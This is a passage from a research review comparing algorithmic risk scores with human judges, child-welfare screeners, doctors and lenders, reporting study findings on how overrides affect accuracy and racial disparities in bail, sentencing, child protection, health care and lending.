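However, the binding rule's gap is small partly because the rule would release about 90% of defendants without money bail, so the groups could not differ much. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be in the low-risk category (scores of 5 or less). A binding rule that reserved lenient bail for that category would have produced a 10-point gap, slightly larger than the judges' gap. Automation would have reduced the disparity in Kentucky only if the state had also accepted many more releases without money bail.

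The racial results come from a 2024 draft, and Albright's 2025 version leaves them out. They may partly reflect the effect of judges hearing risk levels for the first time. They also compare people with the same score, who might not behave the same way if released.

Demanding money bail less often doesn't always reduce the number of people in jail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Stevenson (2018) followed Kentucky's bail decisions over time and found that the 2011 law changed them considerably but increased releases only slightly. The changes faded as judges returned to their old habits, and both missed court dates and pretrial crime rose.

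Stevenson compared trends before and after the law, a method that assumes nothing else affected releases at the same time. But the law also directed police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of people judges saw. Albright left those offences out of the analysis.

### Age and race in Virginia sentencing

Judges in other states have also used risk tools unevenly. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) examines why decision-makers so often use them inconsistently. One reason is that a judge may have aims that the tool was not designed to serve.

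In Virginia, judges see risk scores when they sentence people for certain felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences became longer for defendants with high scores and shorter for those with low scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges often gave lighter sentences to young defendants, who have high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency because young people may be less to blame for what they do, and a binding score would have prevented that leniency.

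The pattern for race is harder to defend. Albright cites the Virginia study and the Kentucky results as evidence that judges may be more lenient towards white defendants than towards Black defendants with the same score. Again, comparing sentences before and after a state adopts a tool requires assuming that no other change affected them.

It is also hard to tell whether overrides at sentencing are mistakes, because a judge who spares a young defendant may have predicted the risk correctly and decided that other considerations mattered more. Bail is easier to study because the law gives judges a narrower task.

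### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

The most detailed evidence on overrides comes from a large mid-Atlantic city that has used a risk tool since the mid-2000s. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analyses 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided there between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges saw a recommendation and two risk scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for new crime. The algorithm recommended detention only for people with the highest new-crime score, about 16% of defendants.

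Judges usually decided before the hearing, based on a written report. The report contained everything the algorithm used, plus the defendant's race, gender, address and detailed charges, and any concerns raised by a court officer. Of the people the algorithm recommended detaining, 54% went free, and of those it recommended releasing, 12% stayed in jail.

A judge might override a recommendation simply because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To separate this preference from the quality of the judge's predictions, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who released 85% of defendants with a rule that released the 85% with the lowest risk scores. If the people the judge released got into trouble more often than the people the rule would have released, the judge's overrides made the decisions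 less accurate.

Angelova and colleagues estimated how detained people would have behaved by extrapolating from lenient judges, as Arnold and colleagues had done, in three steps:

1. Take all the defendants whose scores are low enough for the rule to release them.
2. For each judge, plot the share of these defendants released against the share of those released who got into trouble.
3. Draw a line through the points and extend it to a release rate of 100%.

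The end of the line is the estimated misconduct rate if everyone in the pool were released. The estimate was 13.8% for people whom the algorithm recommended releasing and 14.7% for all defendants.

At the same release rate, misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points higher with judges than with the algorithm. Judges released 83% of defendants, so for every hundred defendants, they released about two more people who missed court or were arrested again than the algorithm would have. They also kept about two more people in jail who would have stayed out of trouble.

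About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. The share that did worse ranged from 87% to 98% under other ways of setting the cutoff or adjusting for the time of the hearing.

Angelova and colleagues also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing people at random, but this estimate is much less certain. It falls to 41% without adjusting for when the hearing took place, and to 20% when only missed court dates count as misconduct.

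For the same reason, the estimates imply that releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But the number of incidents would have risen from about 13 to 15 per hundred defendants, because more people would have been free.

These results depend on three assumptions:

- Judges working at the same time receive similar cases.
- The line continues in the same direction up to a release rate of 100%.
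- Judges try only to prevent misconduct, as the law requires.

The second assumption is especially important because, without any assumption about how detained people would have behaved, the share of judges who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A compromise is to extend the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assume the worst about the algorithm's remaining releases. Even then, at least 87% of judges do worse than the algorithm.

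These findings are less favourable to judges than those from Dane County, partly because the recommendations there were harsher than the judge's decisions, whereas this comparison holds harshness equal. The Dane County judge may also have learned more from lawyers, who had little influence on decisions in the mid-Atlantic city.

A court is unlikely to adopt the policy in this comparison, which gives the algorithm a different release rate for each judge, from just above 70% to over 95%. A binding rule would apply one rate to everybody, and the choice of rate would also affect the racial gap.

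### What the better judges did

Angelova and colleagues compared judges who had at least a 90% chance of doing worse than the algorithm with the rest, whom they call high-skill. This definition makes the high-skill group larger than the best 10% of judges. High-skill judges handled about a fifth of the cases. Misconduct was 1.5 points lower in their cases than under the algorithm, and 3.5 points higher in the other judges' cases.

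The high-skill judges and the less accurate judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and gave similar weight to the information it used. They differed more in how they used information the algorithm lacked. Among defendants with similar scores and records, the less accurate judges were 9 percentage points less likely to release someone with an out-of-state address, while the high-skill judges were 3 points less likely. The researchers found that having an out-of-state address does little to predict misconduct.

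High-skill judges also relied less on money bail and more on conditions such as supervision or treatment for drug and alcohol problems. These conditions may have helped prevent misconduct, so part of the judges' advantage may not come from better predictions.

Experience didn't predict which judges would do well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the high-skill group, and no other background characteristic had a statistically significant effect.

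### What overrides did to the racial gap

Together, the overrides barely changed the city's racial gap in release rates. The rates below are calculated from the published number of cases of each kind and the share with white defendants.

| | White | Non-white |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm recommended release | 87% | 83% |
| Detained, of those recommended for release | 10% | 13% |
| Released, of those recommended for detention | 54% | 53% |
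| Released in practice | 85% | 81% |

Judges made harsh overrides more often for non-white defendants, which widened the racial gap by about 2 points. Lenient overrides narrowed it by about as much. Judges rejected recommendations to detain at almost the same rate for both groups, but non-white defendants were more likely to have such a recommendation, so a larger share of them benefited. The gap was about 4 points both before and after the overrides.

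Some of the harsh overrides may reflect differences in wealth, because Angelova and colleagues count defendants as detained if they couldn't pay the bail a judge set.

The result is less favourable to the judges when the comparison is between white and non-white defendants with the same potential for misconduct. At the same release rate, 67% of judges produced a wider gap between these defendants than the algorithm did, and the rest produced a narrower one.

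Poor prediction can increase this unwarranted disparity even if the overall gap stays the same. Suppose that 30% of one group and 20% of another would offend if released, and that the first group's detention rate is 4 points higher. If a rule is 20 points more likely to detain would-be offenders than harmless people in each group, the difference in behaviour explains 2 points of the gap (20% of the 10-point difference in offending). The other 2 points are unwarranted. If a judge's decisions are unrelated to how people would behave, all 4 points are unwarranted.

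This may help explain why accuracy and fairness tended to go together. A judge whose unwarranted disparity was one point wider was about 16 points less likely to be in the high-skill group. Angelova and colleagues conclude that high-skill judges generally did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and racial fairness, though they did not eliminate the disparity. But differences in disparity explained only 6% of the variation in which judges were high-skill, so accurate judges are not always fair.

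Some judges may also have treated race itself as relevant. Among defendants with similar scores, records and circumstances, the less accurate judges were 1.4 percentage points more likely to release white people, while the more accurate judges released both racial groups at the same rate. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the less accurate ones were more likely to say that race mattered in setting money bail. Neither source is conclusive, because the difference between the two groups of judges in the court records could be due to chance and the survey was small.

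A clearer racial difference appeared after judges heard a case involving someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. Over the next four shifts, the chance of release in unrelated cases fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants but by only 0.7 points for white defendants. Most of the people affected were low-risk defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing. Misconduct among those released barely changed, so the extra caution seems to have achieved little. Under a fixed rule, the earlier case would not have affected these decisions.

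This comparison assumes that release rates would have followed the same path if the judges had not heard the violent case. Rates showed no sign of falling before that case, and they returned to normal within a few shifts.

The algorithm predicted more accurately than 92% of judges for white defendants and 80% for non-white defendants, though the difference could be due to chance. Automation might therefore improve accuracy more for white defendants while still reducing the unwarranted disparity.

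### Differences within courts and between them

Judges can create a racial gap by overriding a tool differently for Black and white defendants. Even if every judge treats both groups alike, a gap can arise if judges follow the tool less often in the courts where most Black defendants appear.

Suppose two courts each have 100 low-risk defendants, and a new tool recommends releasing all of them without money bail. The first court has 95 white and 5 Black defendants, and it grants lenient bail to 50% of each group. The second has 50 of each and grants it to 35% of each group. Neither court has a racial gap, but across both courts, 45% of white and 36% of Black defendants receive lenient bail.

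Most of the racial difference in Kentucky seems to have arisen because judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation. In over half of the state's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. Statewide, the recommendation's effect was 8 percentage points smaller for Black defendants. When Albright's analysis accounted for differences in how each judge responded to the recommendation, this gap shrank by three-quarters, to about 2 points, and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 points higher responded about 4 points less to the recommendation.

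Stevenson reached a similar conclusion about releases from jail. Judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the 2011 law, but Stevenson found no remaining change in racial disparities after allowing trends to differ between courts.

It isn't clear why judges with more Black defendants responded less. Albright suggests that a recommendation may offer less protection from public criticism in racially mixed places, which would fit McLaughlin and Spiess's theory about blame. But the counties also differ in other ways. The link between having more Black defendants and responding less stayed about as large after accounting for crime, elections and judges' backgrounds, but it was no longer statistically significant after accounting for whether the county was rural.

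In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, defendants arrested at the same time and place have the same chance of getting any particular judge, whatever their race. Differences between judges therefore can't create much of a racial gap among these defendants, so a gap between those who would behave alike must come mainly from how individual judges decide.

The two causes call for different responses. Teaching Kentucky's judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would have done little to narrow the gap, which came mostly from differences between counties. Persuading the reluctant courts to follow the recommendation, or making it binding, could have narrowed it. In the city, a court could instead let only the most accurate judges override the algorithm.

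Choosing those judges would be difficult. Angelova and colleagues had about 600 cases per judge on average, but their estimates were generally too imprecise to show reliably how any one judge compared with the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of the cases helped predict results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after a correction for chance variation. But a court deciding about an individual judge could not rely on that correction, and without it the earlier results explained only 8% of the variation in the later ones.

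## Records from child welfare and health care

Judges' overrides widened the racial gap in Kentucky and left it almost unchanged in the mid-Atlantic city. At a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff often departed from a risk score, and their decisions produced a much smaller gap than the score would have alone. In a health care programme that used a biased score, doctors' choices made little difference. The hotline staff and the doctors differed in what information they had beyond the score's inputs and in which cases reached them.

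### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced its screening tool in August 2016. About 13.5% of the county's residents are Black, but more than half of the reports to its child protection agency involve a Black child. State law requires the agency to investigate reports of abuse. For other reports, mostly of neglect, a call screener recommends whether to investigate and a supervisor decides. Both can look up the family's past contact with child protection, the courts, jails and health services. Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2018) note that reading the full history of everyone named in a call could take hours.

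The first version of the tool combined two models. One estimated the chance that someone would report the child again within two years if the agency did not investigate. The other estimated the chance that the child would enter foster care within two years if the agency did. Both used a scale from 1 to 20, and the screener saw only the highest score that either model gave to any child in the report.

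If a child's foster care score was 18 or more, the screen showed a message that an investigation was mandatory, though a supervisor could override the message by recording a reason. The tool therefore gave staff only a score for most reports, but for the riskiest it gave a recommendation that took some effort to reject.

### Whether workers followed wrong scores

For more than a year, a technical fault caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Database searches returned zeros for existing records, so a family with a long history could appear to have none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether workers had followed the wrong ones.

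Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. More than half of the investigated children whose scores were too low then had a case opened for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem justified. Children who should have had the mandatory message were investigated at about the same rate even when their displayed foster care score was more than 12 points too low.

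The evidence is weaker for scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all the children with a mandatory message and 57% of those who had one by mistake. In a follow-up with the same title, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) found signs that a mistaken message still made an investigation more likely, but only 41 reports had one, too few to be sure.

The follow-up also found that the fault did not affect reports at random. Reports with understated scores may have been more alarming in other ways, and workers may have responded to what they heard in the call without noticing that the score was wrong. The results show that workers did not follow the score blindly, but they do not show how often workers recognised an error.

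Workers could still see the correct records in the county's system, and many had made these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well. The fault was also in the model's inputs, whereas a biased label, meaning a flawed choice of outcome for the model to predict, may be harder to notice because every record can still be correct.

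### The tool alone and the workers who used it

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared the workers' decisions with a simulated rule that would investigate every child with a score of 15 or more. The rule's racial gap was 20 percentage points and the workers' was 9. The county then supplied better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in an *Extended Analysis* of the same study, recalculated the investigation rates:

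| | Black children | White children | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Tool alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

In the corrected data, the rule selects about 59% of these children for investigation, while the workers investigated about 47%. This difference could explain some of the difference between the gaps, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. A narrower rule that selected only children with the mandatory message would cover about 27% of them and still have a gap of 11.7 points. Fogliato and colleagues avoided the problem by having the tool select as many reports as the workers investigated. The tool's gap was then 15 points (66% of reports involving a Black child and 51% of others), while the workers' gap was 9 points (62% and 53%).

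The gap was smaller even though workers' overrides were less favourable to Black families than to white families. In the original data, workers declined to investigate 31% of the Black children and 35% of the white children whom the rule would have investigated. They investigated 45% of the Black children and 40% of the white children whom the rule would have left alone. If workers had overridden the rule at the same average rates for both groups, the gap would have been about 5 points instead of 9.

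The gap shrank mainly because workers overrode the rule so often. Random overrides would also have narrowed it, so whether the workers' overrides were better than random ones depends on their reasons.

### What workers said they were correcting

Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in 2021. Workers' most basic complaint was that the tool did not properly account for the allegation itself. One screener recommended investigating a family with a score of only 11 because the report combined alleged drug use, young children, serious dental problems and a recent truancy case. The screener said one or two of these concerns would not have been enough. Another wanted to reject a report with a score of 20 because the child was already in custody, so a home visit would achieve nothing.

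Nine of the thirteen workers said the tool gave scores that were too high to families with many public records and too low to families with few. The county's data show when a family uses a public clinic but not when it pays for private therapy. This could affect Black families more, because on average they have more contact with public services. However, the county says that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, so the workers may have been wrong about benefits even if they were right about other records.

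Five screeners also mentioned racial bias in who gets reported. They said they didn't base decisions on race but did consider whether prejudice had influenced a report, for instance when a caller treated swearing at a child as abuse.

Workers also objected to what the tool predicted, which was second reports and entry into foster care. A second report may come from a feuding ex-partner or concern something unrelated to the first. A child may enter foster care because of a conflict with a parent, without any abuse. Foster care also depends on the agency's own actions, since the agency is less likely to remove a child from a family it never visits. The workers were looking for more immediate dangers, such as an empty fridge or a carer on drugs.

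The county partly agreed. Its human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions of the tool predict only removal from home, because a high chance of another report could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect. This change addressed the objection to predicting repeat reports, but the objection to predicting foster care placement remains.

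These explanations are plausible, but they don't establish what narrowed the gap. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when staff were using a newer version of the tool. The researchers had also shown workers figures on racial disparities before asking how they kept decisions fair. Some workers said any reduction in the gap was unintentional.

### Before and after the tool

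The comparison with the tool alone concerns a policy that the county never adopted. In *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used 79,725 reports from 2010 to 2019 to study whether the tool's actual introduction changed the gap that workers had produced without it. They counted a report as Black if it involved at least one Black child.

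Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated reports about Black children at a rate 10.9 percentage points higher than reports about white children. Afterward, the gap fell by 3.3 points. Among reports with similar allegations and the same risk score, it fell by about half, from 6.4 points to 3.3.

The three studies that measured investigation rates can be set side by side:

| Racial gap in investigations (points) | Unaided | Assisted | Tool alone |
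|---|---|---|---|
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | not estimated |

The two studies that estimated gaps under both assistance and automation found a much smaller gap with assistance (middle and right-hand columns). The studies' results differ on how assistance compares with unaided decisions (left-hand and middle columns). One reason may be that the two earlier studies used only 19 months of data from before the tool was introduced, while the third used more than six years. Fogliato and colleagues' estimates were also too imprecise to rule out a modest narrowing of the gap.

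A tool with a large gap of its own could still narrow the workers' gap because the workers' gap had two sources. Black families had higher scores on average, and workers investigated Black families more often than white families with the same score. A binding rule would remove the second source, because it treats equal scores equally, but the difference in average scores would then have its full effect. Workers who use the score only as advice can reduce the second source without following the score closely enough to increase the effect of the first by as much.

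The mandatory message probably caused much of this narrowing, because workers had been more likely to leave high-scoring white families alone and the message made that harder. Among reports with scores of 18 to 20, the racial gap fell by 6 points, or 65%, and the reduction lasted. Across all reports, the gap fell sharply at first and then partly returned. In the Colorado trial, where the tool made no recommendation, Grimon and Mills found that the gap narrowed among low-scoring children instead.

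The gap in removals from home also fell. Reports about Black children had been about 3.5 percentage points more likely to lead to a removal within three months, and this difference shrank by 1.7 points. Rittenhouse and colleagues used abuse reports as a comparison to separate the tool's effect from other changes, because the agency had to investigate those reports with or without the tool. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

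Investigation rates have no such comparison group, so the result depends on the assumption that Black and white rates would otherwise have followed the same trend. Cheng and colleagues point out that the agency changed other practices around the same time. In its summary of a later evaluation, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), the county attributes the reduction in racial differences to the tool together with the surrounding changes in policy and practice. Two of the three researchers behind the 2026 study built the tool and still work with the county.

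Even a real reduction in disparity may not help Black families. After the county's first evaluation, NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that opposes needless investigations, objected on its blog that the gap in opened cases had narrowed because the agency opened more cases against white families. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether those children were in danger.

### Whether a smaller gap cost accuracy

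Cheng and colleagues first found that the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, while the workers were right for 46.5%. This suggested that the workers had given up accuracy for a smaller gap between groups. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that neither could be called more accurate.

Both figures depend on a questionable measure. An investigation counts as correct if someone reported the child again within two months or the child entered foster care within two years, and a decision not to investigate counts as correct if neither happened. But the decision can affect these outcomes. Suppose a child is in danger, and the tool's decision would have been to investigate but the workers chose not to. Without a visit, the child is less likely to enter foster care, so the tool's decision may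 count as a mistake even though a visit would have revealed the danger. The workers were also trying to judge immediate safety, which this measure does not capture.

There is better evidence on whether assistance made decisions less accurate than they had been without the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues report three kinds of possible error, which appear here as shares of each group's reports:

| | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
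|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not investigated, but a child removed within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| Investigated, with no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, with no allegation confirmed | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

All three fell for both groups, so narrowing the gap in investigations does not seem to have reduced accuracy. Misses fell by 22% for white reports and 11% for Black reports, which suggests that the tool led workers to investigate high-risk white families they would previously have left alone. This partly answers the objection that the agency had merely investigated more white families, whatever their risk.

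The racial gaps in these errors changed much less than the gap in investigations. The difference in misses stayed at 1.5 points, and the difference in investigations without a removal fell from 5.8 to 5.6 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, investigations without a removal became more common for both races, though some of those families may have received useful help.

Removal is also a doubtful measure of whether a child was in danger. If the agency removes Black children too readily, some decisions to leave a Black child at home will wrongly count as misses. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the tool is unlikely to have changed how often this happens, because investigators don't see the score. Their argument supports comparisons over time more than comparisons between races.

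An earlier evaluation was less favourable. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) found that accuracy improved for children the agency investigated but may have fallen slightly for those it did not. It also found that the racial gap in accuracy may have grown.

### A health score that predicted cost

Health systems use commercial scores to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found that one widely used score was a prediction of a patient's future costs, used as a measure of need. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients have less access to care. Black patients were therefore considerably sicker than white patients with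 the same score.

A model can predict costs well for both races and still have this bias. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, correcting the bias would raise the share of patients receiving extra help who are Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The programme automated some decisions and assisted doctors with others. Patients with scores above a high threshold qualified automatically, and those above a lower one were referred to a doctor, who considered whether to enrol them. The doctors could see how ill a patient was, so they could in principle have corrected the bias. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors' choices offset only a small part of it, and that retraining the model to predict health instead of cost would have offset far more.

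Even excellent doctors might fall short. For example, suppose 20 patients in each of two groups need extra care, but the score understates need in group B.

| Patients who need extra care | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolled automatically | 10 | 4 |
| Sent to a doctor | 6 | 8 |
| Below both thresholds | 4 | 8 |

Automatic enrolment alone misses 50% of people in need in group A and 80% in group B, a gap of 30 percentage points. If doctors recognise half of the need they see, the gap falls to 25 points. If they recognise all of it, the gap is still 20 points, because twice as many patients in group B never reach a doctor. A model trained on a measure of illness that is equally accurate for both groups could correct the ranking before either threshold applied.

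Retraining works only if a better label exists. Health records contain signs of illness as well as costs, so developers could train on illness instead. A child protection agency has no comparable record of which children are in danger. It records reports, investigations and removals, all of which depend on decisions that may be biased.

People can correct a biased label only when they have information that it leaves out. Allegheny's workers heard the allegation and could recognise a malicious report or a child who was already in custody. Doctors could see illness that had not led to spending, but only in patients referred to them because of the score. They would also have needed to realise that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score, which is hard to detect one patient at a time.

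Hotline workers are similarly limited because they see only the families that someone has reported. One screener described a white teenager who needed nine root canals and seven fillings. His dentist had tried for five years to get him to come in but never reported the family, which the screener attributed to race. Neither the tool nor its users could correct that omission until someone else called the hotline.

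## Records from lending and recruitment

Judges and child protection staff mostly kept the final decision, so researchers had to simulate what automation would have done. Some American lenders did automate decisions, and Black-owned firms then received a larger share of those lenders' loans. On a Danish job portal, however, recruiters contacted women and men at more equal rates than the portal's model would have, according to another simulation.

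### Pandemic loans to small firms

In April 2020, the US government began offering emergency loans to small firms through the Paycheck Protection Program. Private lenders decided which firms to serve, but they took almost no risk because the government guaranteed every loan in full. They also couldn't vary the terms. A firm could borrow 2.5 times its monthly payroll at 1% interest, and it didn't have to repay the loan if it spent the money on wages and other approved costs.

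Lenders normally have a reason to treat riskier applicants differently, which makes it hard to tell whether a racial gap reflects risk or discrimination. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024) used the programme to avoid this problem in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*. The software they studied checked payroll documents, looked for signs of fraud and applied the programme's rules, but did not score firms on how likely they were to repay.

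The researchers examined 4.2 million loans and inferred each business owner's race from name and location. Black-owned firms received 26.5% of the loans from fintechs, which are online lenders with highly automated processes. They received 3.3% of the loans from small banks, where staff did most of the work by hand, and 6.2% of those from the four largest banks, which combined software with staff. Fintechs made 17% of all the loans but 54% of those to Black-owned firms.

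Some of this difference came from the firms themselves. Lenders earned a 5% fee on loans of up to $350,000, so they received about $1,200 for a loan of $24,000, the average for Black-owned firms, and about $5,500 for one of $110,000, the average for white-owned firms. Banks that processed applications by hand had a reason to start with the larger ones. Traditional banks also had fewer branches in minority neighbourhoods, which mattered less for online lenders.

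Among firms whose loans came through in the same week, Black-owned firms were 26 percentage points more likely than others to have borrowed from a fintech. When Howell and colleagues also accounted for loan size, location, industry and type of business, the difference fell to 12 points. After the same adjustments, Black-owned firms were 8.2 points less likely than others to have borrowed from a small or medium-sized bank, but only 0.8 points less likely to have borrowed from one of the four largest. A lender may therefore be able to avoid most of the gap without removing staff entirely, though large banks differ from small ones in many other ways.

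### What changed when banks automated

Twenty small and medium-sized banks automated during the programme, mostly by passing applications to an outside software company. At banks that used the main supplier, applicants saw the same website as before, but the supplier's software now checked the documents and made the decision. On average, the share of these banks' loans that went to Black-owned firms rose from 4.4% to 12.0%.

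Lending to Black-owned firms was also growing elsewhere, so Howell and colleagues compared the twenty banks with 3,941 that did not automate. They estimated that automation raised the share of loans going to Black-owned firms by 6 percentage points, or 4.3 points after accounting for the firms' characteristics. Even the smaller estimate is almost as large as the twenty banks' share before they automated.

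The shares at both sets of banks had followed similar trends in the three months before automation. But each bank chose whether to automate, and those that did might also have started looking for new customers. The loan records also leave out unsuccessful applications, so they can't show whether more Black-owned firms applied or the banks approved more of their applications. Speed probably played a part. An official at one bank recalled that software handled in two days as many loans as staff had processed by hand in ten.

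Stronger evidence on approval comes from Lendio, an online marketplace that forwarded applications to about 300 lenders. Applicants could not choose the lender, and Lendio's executives told the researchers that the choice was random after accounting for loan size, location and each lender's capacity. The table shows outcomes for applications sent to only one kind of lender. Small banks are a subset of conventional lenders, and the differences are between Black-owned firms and otherwise similar firms.

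| Lender | Got a loan from that lender | Difference for Black-owned firms (points) | Got no loan from anyone | Difference for Black-owned firms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fintechs | 23.9% | 0.0 | 39.9% | +0.6 |
| Conventional lenders | 31.6% | −3.9 | 36.4% | +5.8 |
| Small banks | 38.2% | −5.6 | 37.5% | +6.8 |

Fintechs funded a smaller share of applications than conventional lenders did, but they funded Black-owned firms at the same rate as similar firms with other owners. The gap at conventional lenders had lasting consequences because many of the Black-owned firms they turned down never got a loan elsewhere.

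Howell and colleagues attribute part of the gap to racial prejudice among bank staff, since the government's guarantee removed the usual financial reason for treating similar firms differently. They also tested several other explanations:

- Banks did favour their existing customers, but this did not explain the racial gap among about 168,000 borrowers whose bank statements the researchers could examine.
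- Banks might have preferred firms that looked like profitable future customers, but accounting for revenue and cash flow made no difference.
- The researchers found no evidence that different rates of fraud explained the gap.

Automation also had a larger effect in places with more racial hostility. The increase in lending to Black-owned firms was about 20% larger where scores on a test of implicit bias were one standard deviation higher. The pattern was statistically significant for four of the six measures of hostility. This evidence is indirect, because such places may differ in other ways that affect lending. One of the researchers works for Ocrolus, which processes documents for lenders and supplied the bank statements.

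The twenty banks replaced largely manual decisions with automated ones, so the study doesn't show what would have happened if their staff had instead received the software's output as advice.

### Approval and price in mortgage lending

Mortgage lenders decide what to charge as well as whom to approve, and automation may affect the two differently. Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022), in *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, found that Black and Latino borrowers paid higher interest rates than equally risky borrowers, costing them more than $450 million a year. On loans packaged for investors by the government-sponsored companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gap at fintechs was about the same as at other lenders. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, fintechs had smaller gaps on those from 2009 to 2015 and on refinancing loans from 2018 and 2019.

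The results for loan approval were more favourable to automation. *Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2019), an earlier version of the same research, estimated that discrimination had led lenders to reject 0.74 to 1.3 million minority applications from 2009 to 2015. It found no such discrimination by fintechs.

However, the approval estimates have a serious weakness. Bartlett and colleagues' estimated gap in denials, 7 to 10 percentage points, does not account for applicants' credit scores, as Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) point out in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* Using data that include credit scores, Bhutta and colleagues found no clear evidence that fintechs discriminated less.

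*Racial Disparities in the U.S. Mortgage Market* reports a similar split between approval and price. Lenders' use of automated underwriting was associated with smaller gaps in access to loans but slightly larger gaps in cost, although the cost gaps were close to zero overall. One possible reason is that approval depends mainly on whether a borrower meets a standard, while price can also depend on what the borrower will accept. A pricing algorithm that charges more to people who compare fewer offers could charge one group more without using race.

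### What lenders add to an automated recommendation

Most American mortgage lenders run applications through an automated underwriting system, then have an employee called an underwriter make the final decision. The main systems predict default from information such as credit history, debts and savings. They can't use race, ethnicity or neighbourhood. Lenders don't have to follow the recommendations, so the systems assist underwriters with a group-blind prediction.

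Bhutta and colleagues studied nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied 18% of Black applicants and 8% of white applicants. If lenders had always followed the systems' recommendations, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points, because Black applicants had lower credit scores and larger debts relative to their incomes, among other differences.

Lenders' decisions therefore left the overall gap about the same size but changed where it came from. The table shows how much more often lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants than white applicants.

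| Gap in denials compared with white applicants (points) | Black applicants | Hispanic applicants |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 9 | 3.1 |
| Applicants with the same recommendation | 4.3 | 2 |
| Applicants who also had similar finances and applied to the same lender | 2 | 1 |

Less than half of the 9-point gap remains among applicants with the same recommendation. Lenders often departed from the recommendations, so only part of the systems' own gap carried over into lenders' decisions. But those departures added another gap, because lenders were more likely to deny a minority applicant whom the system had accepted and to approve a white applicant whom it had not.

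Much of this second gap came from stricter standards that lenders seem to have applied to everyone. Suppose a system accepts a credit score of 600 but a lender requires 640. If Black applicants are more likely to have scores between the two, the lender's rule widens the gap even if the lender applies it to everyone. Bhutta and colleagues note that such standards may be hard to justify when the government carries most of the risk of default.

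The remaining gap of 1 to 2 points could reflect discrimination or financial details missing from the data, such as cash reserves. The researchers therefore looked at the automated recommendations, which cannot depend on race. Even among applicants with similar recorded finances, the systems recommended denial 1.5 points more often for Black applicants, who must have looked riskier in some way the data didn't capture. Hispanic and Asian applicants showed almost no such difference. The unexplained gaps were also largest at the strictest lenders and close to zero at the most lenient ones. Bhutta and colleagues conclude that unequal treatment accounts for less than the full 1 to 2 points.

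Munnell and colleagues studied lending in the early 1990s and found an unexplained gap of about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues credit the improvement to better compliance with fair lending laws. But lenders also adopted automated underwriting over the same period, so the comparison can't separate the software's effect from the law's. Because of the selective labels problem, these records can't show whether the lenders or the systems made fewer mistakes.

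### A gap that disappears at the end of the month

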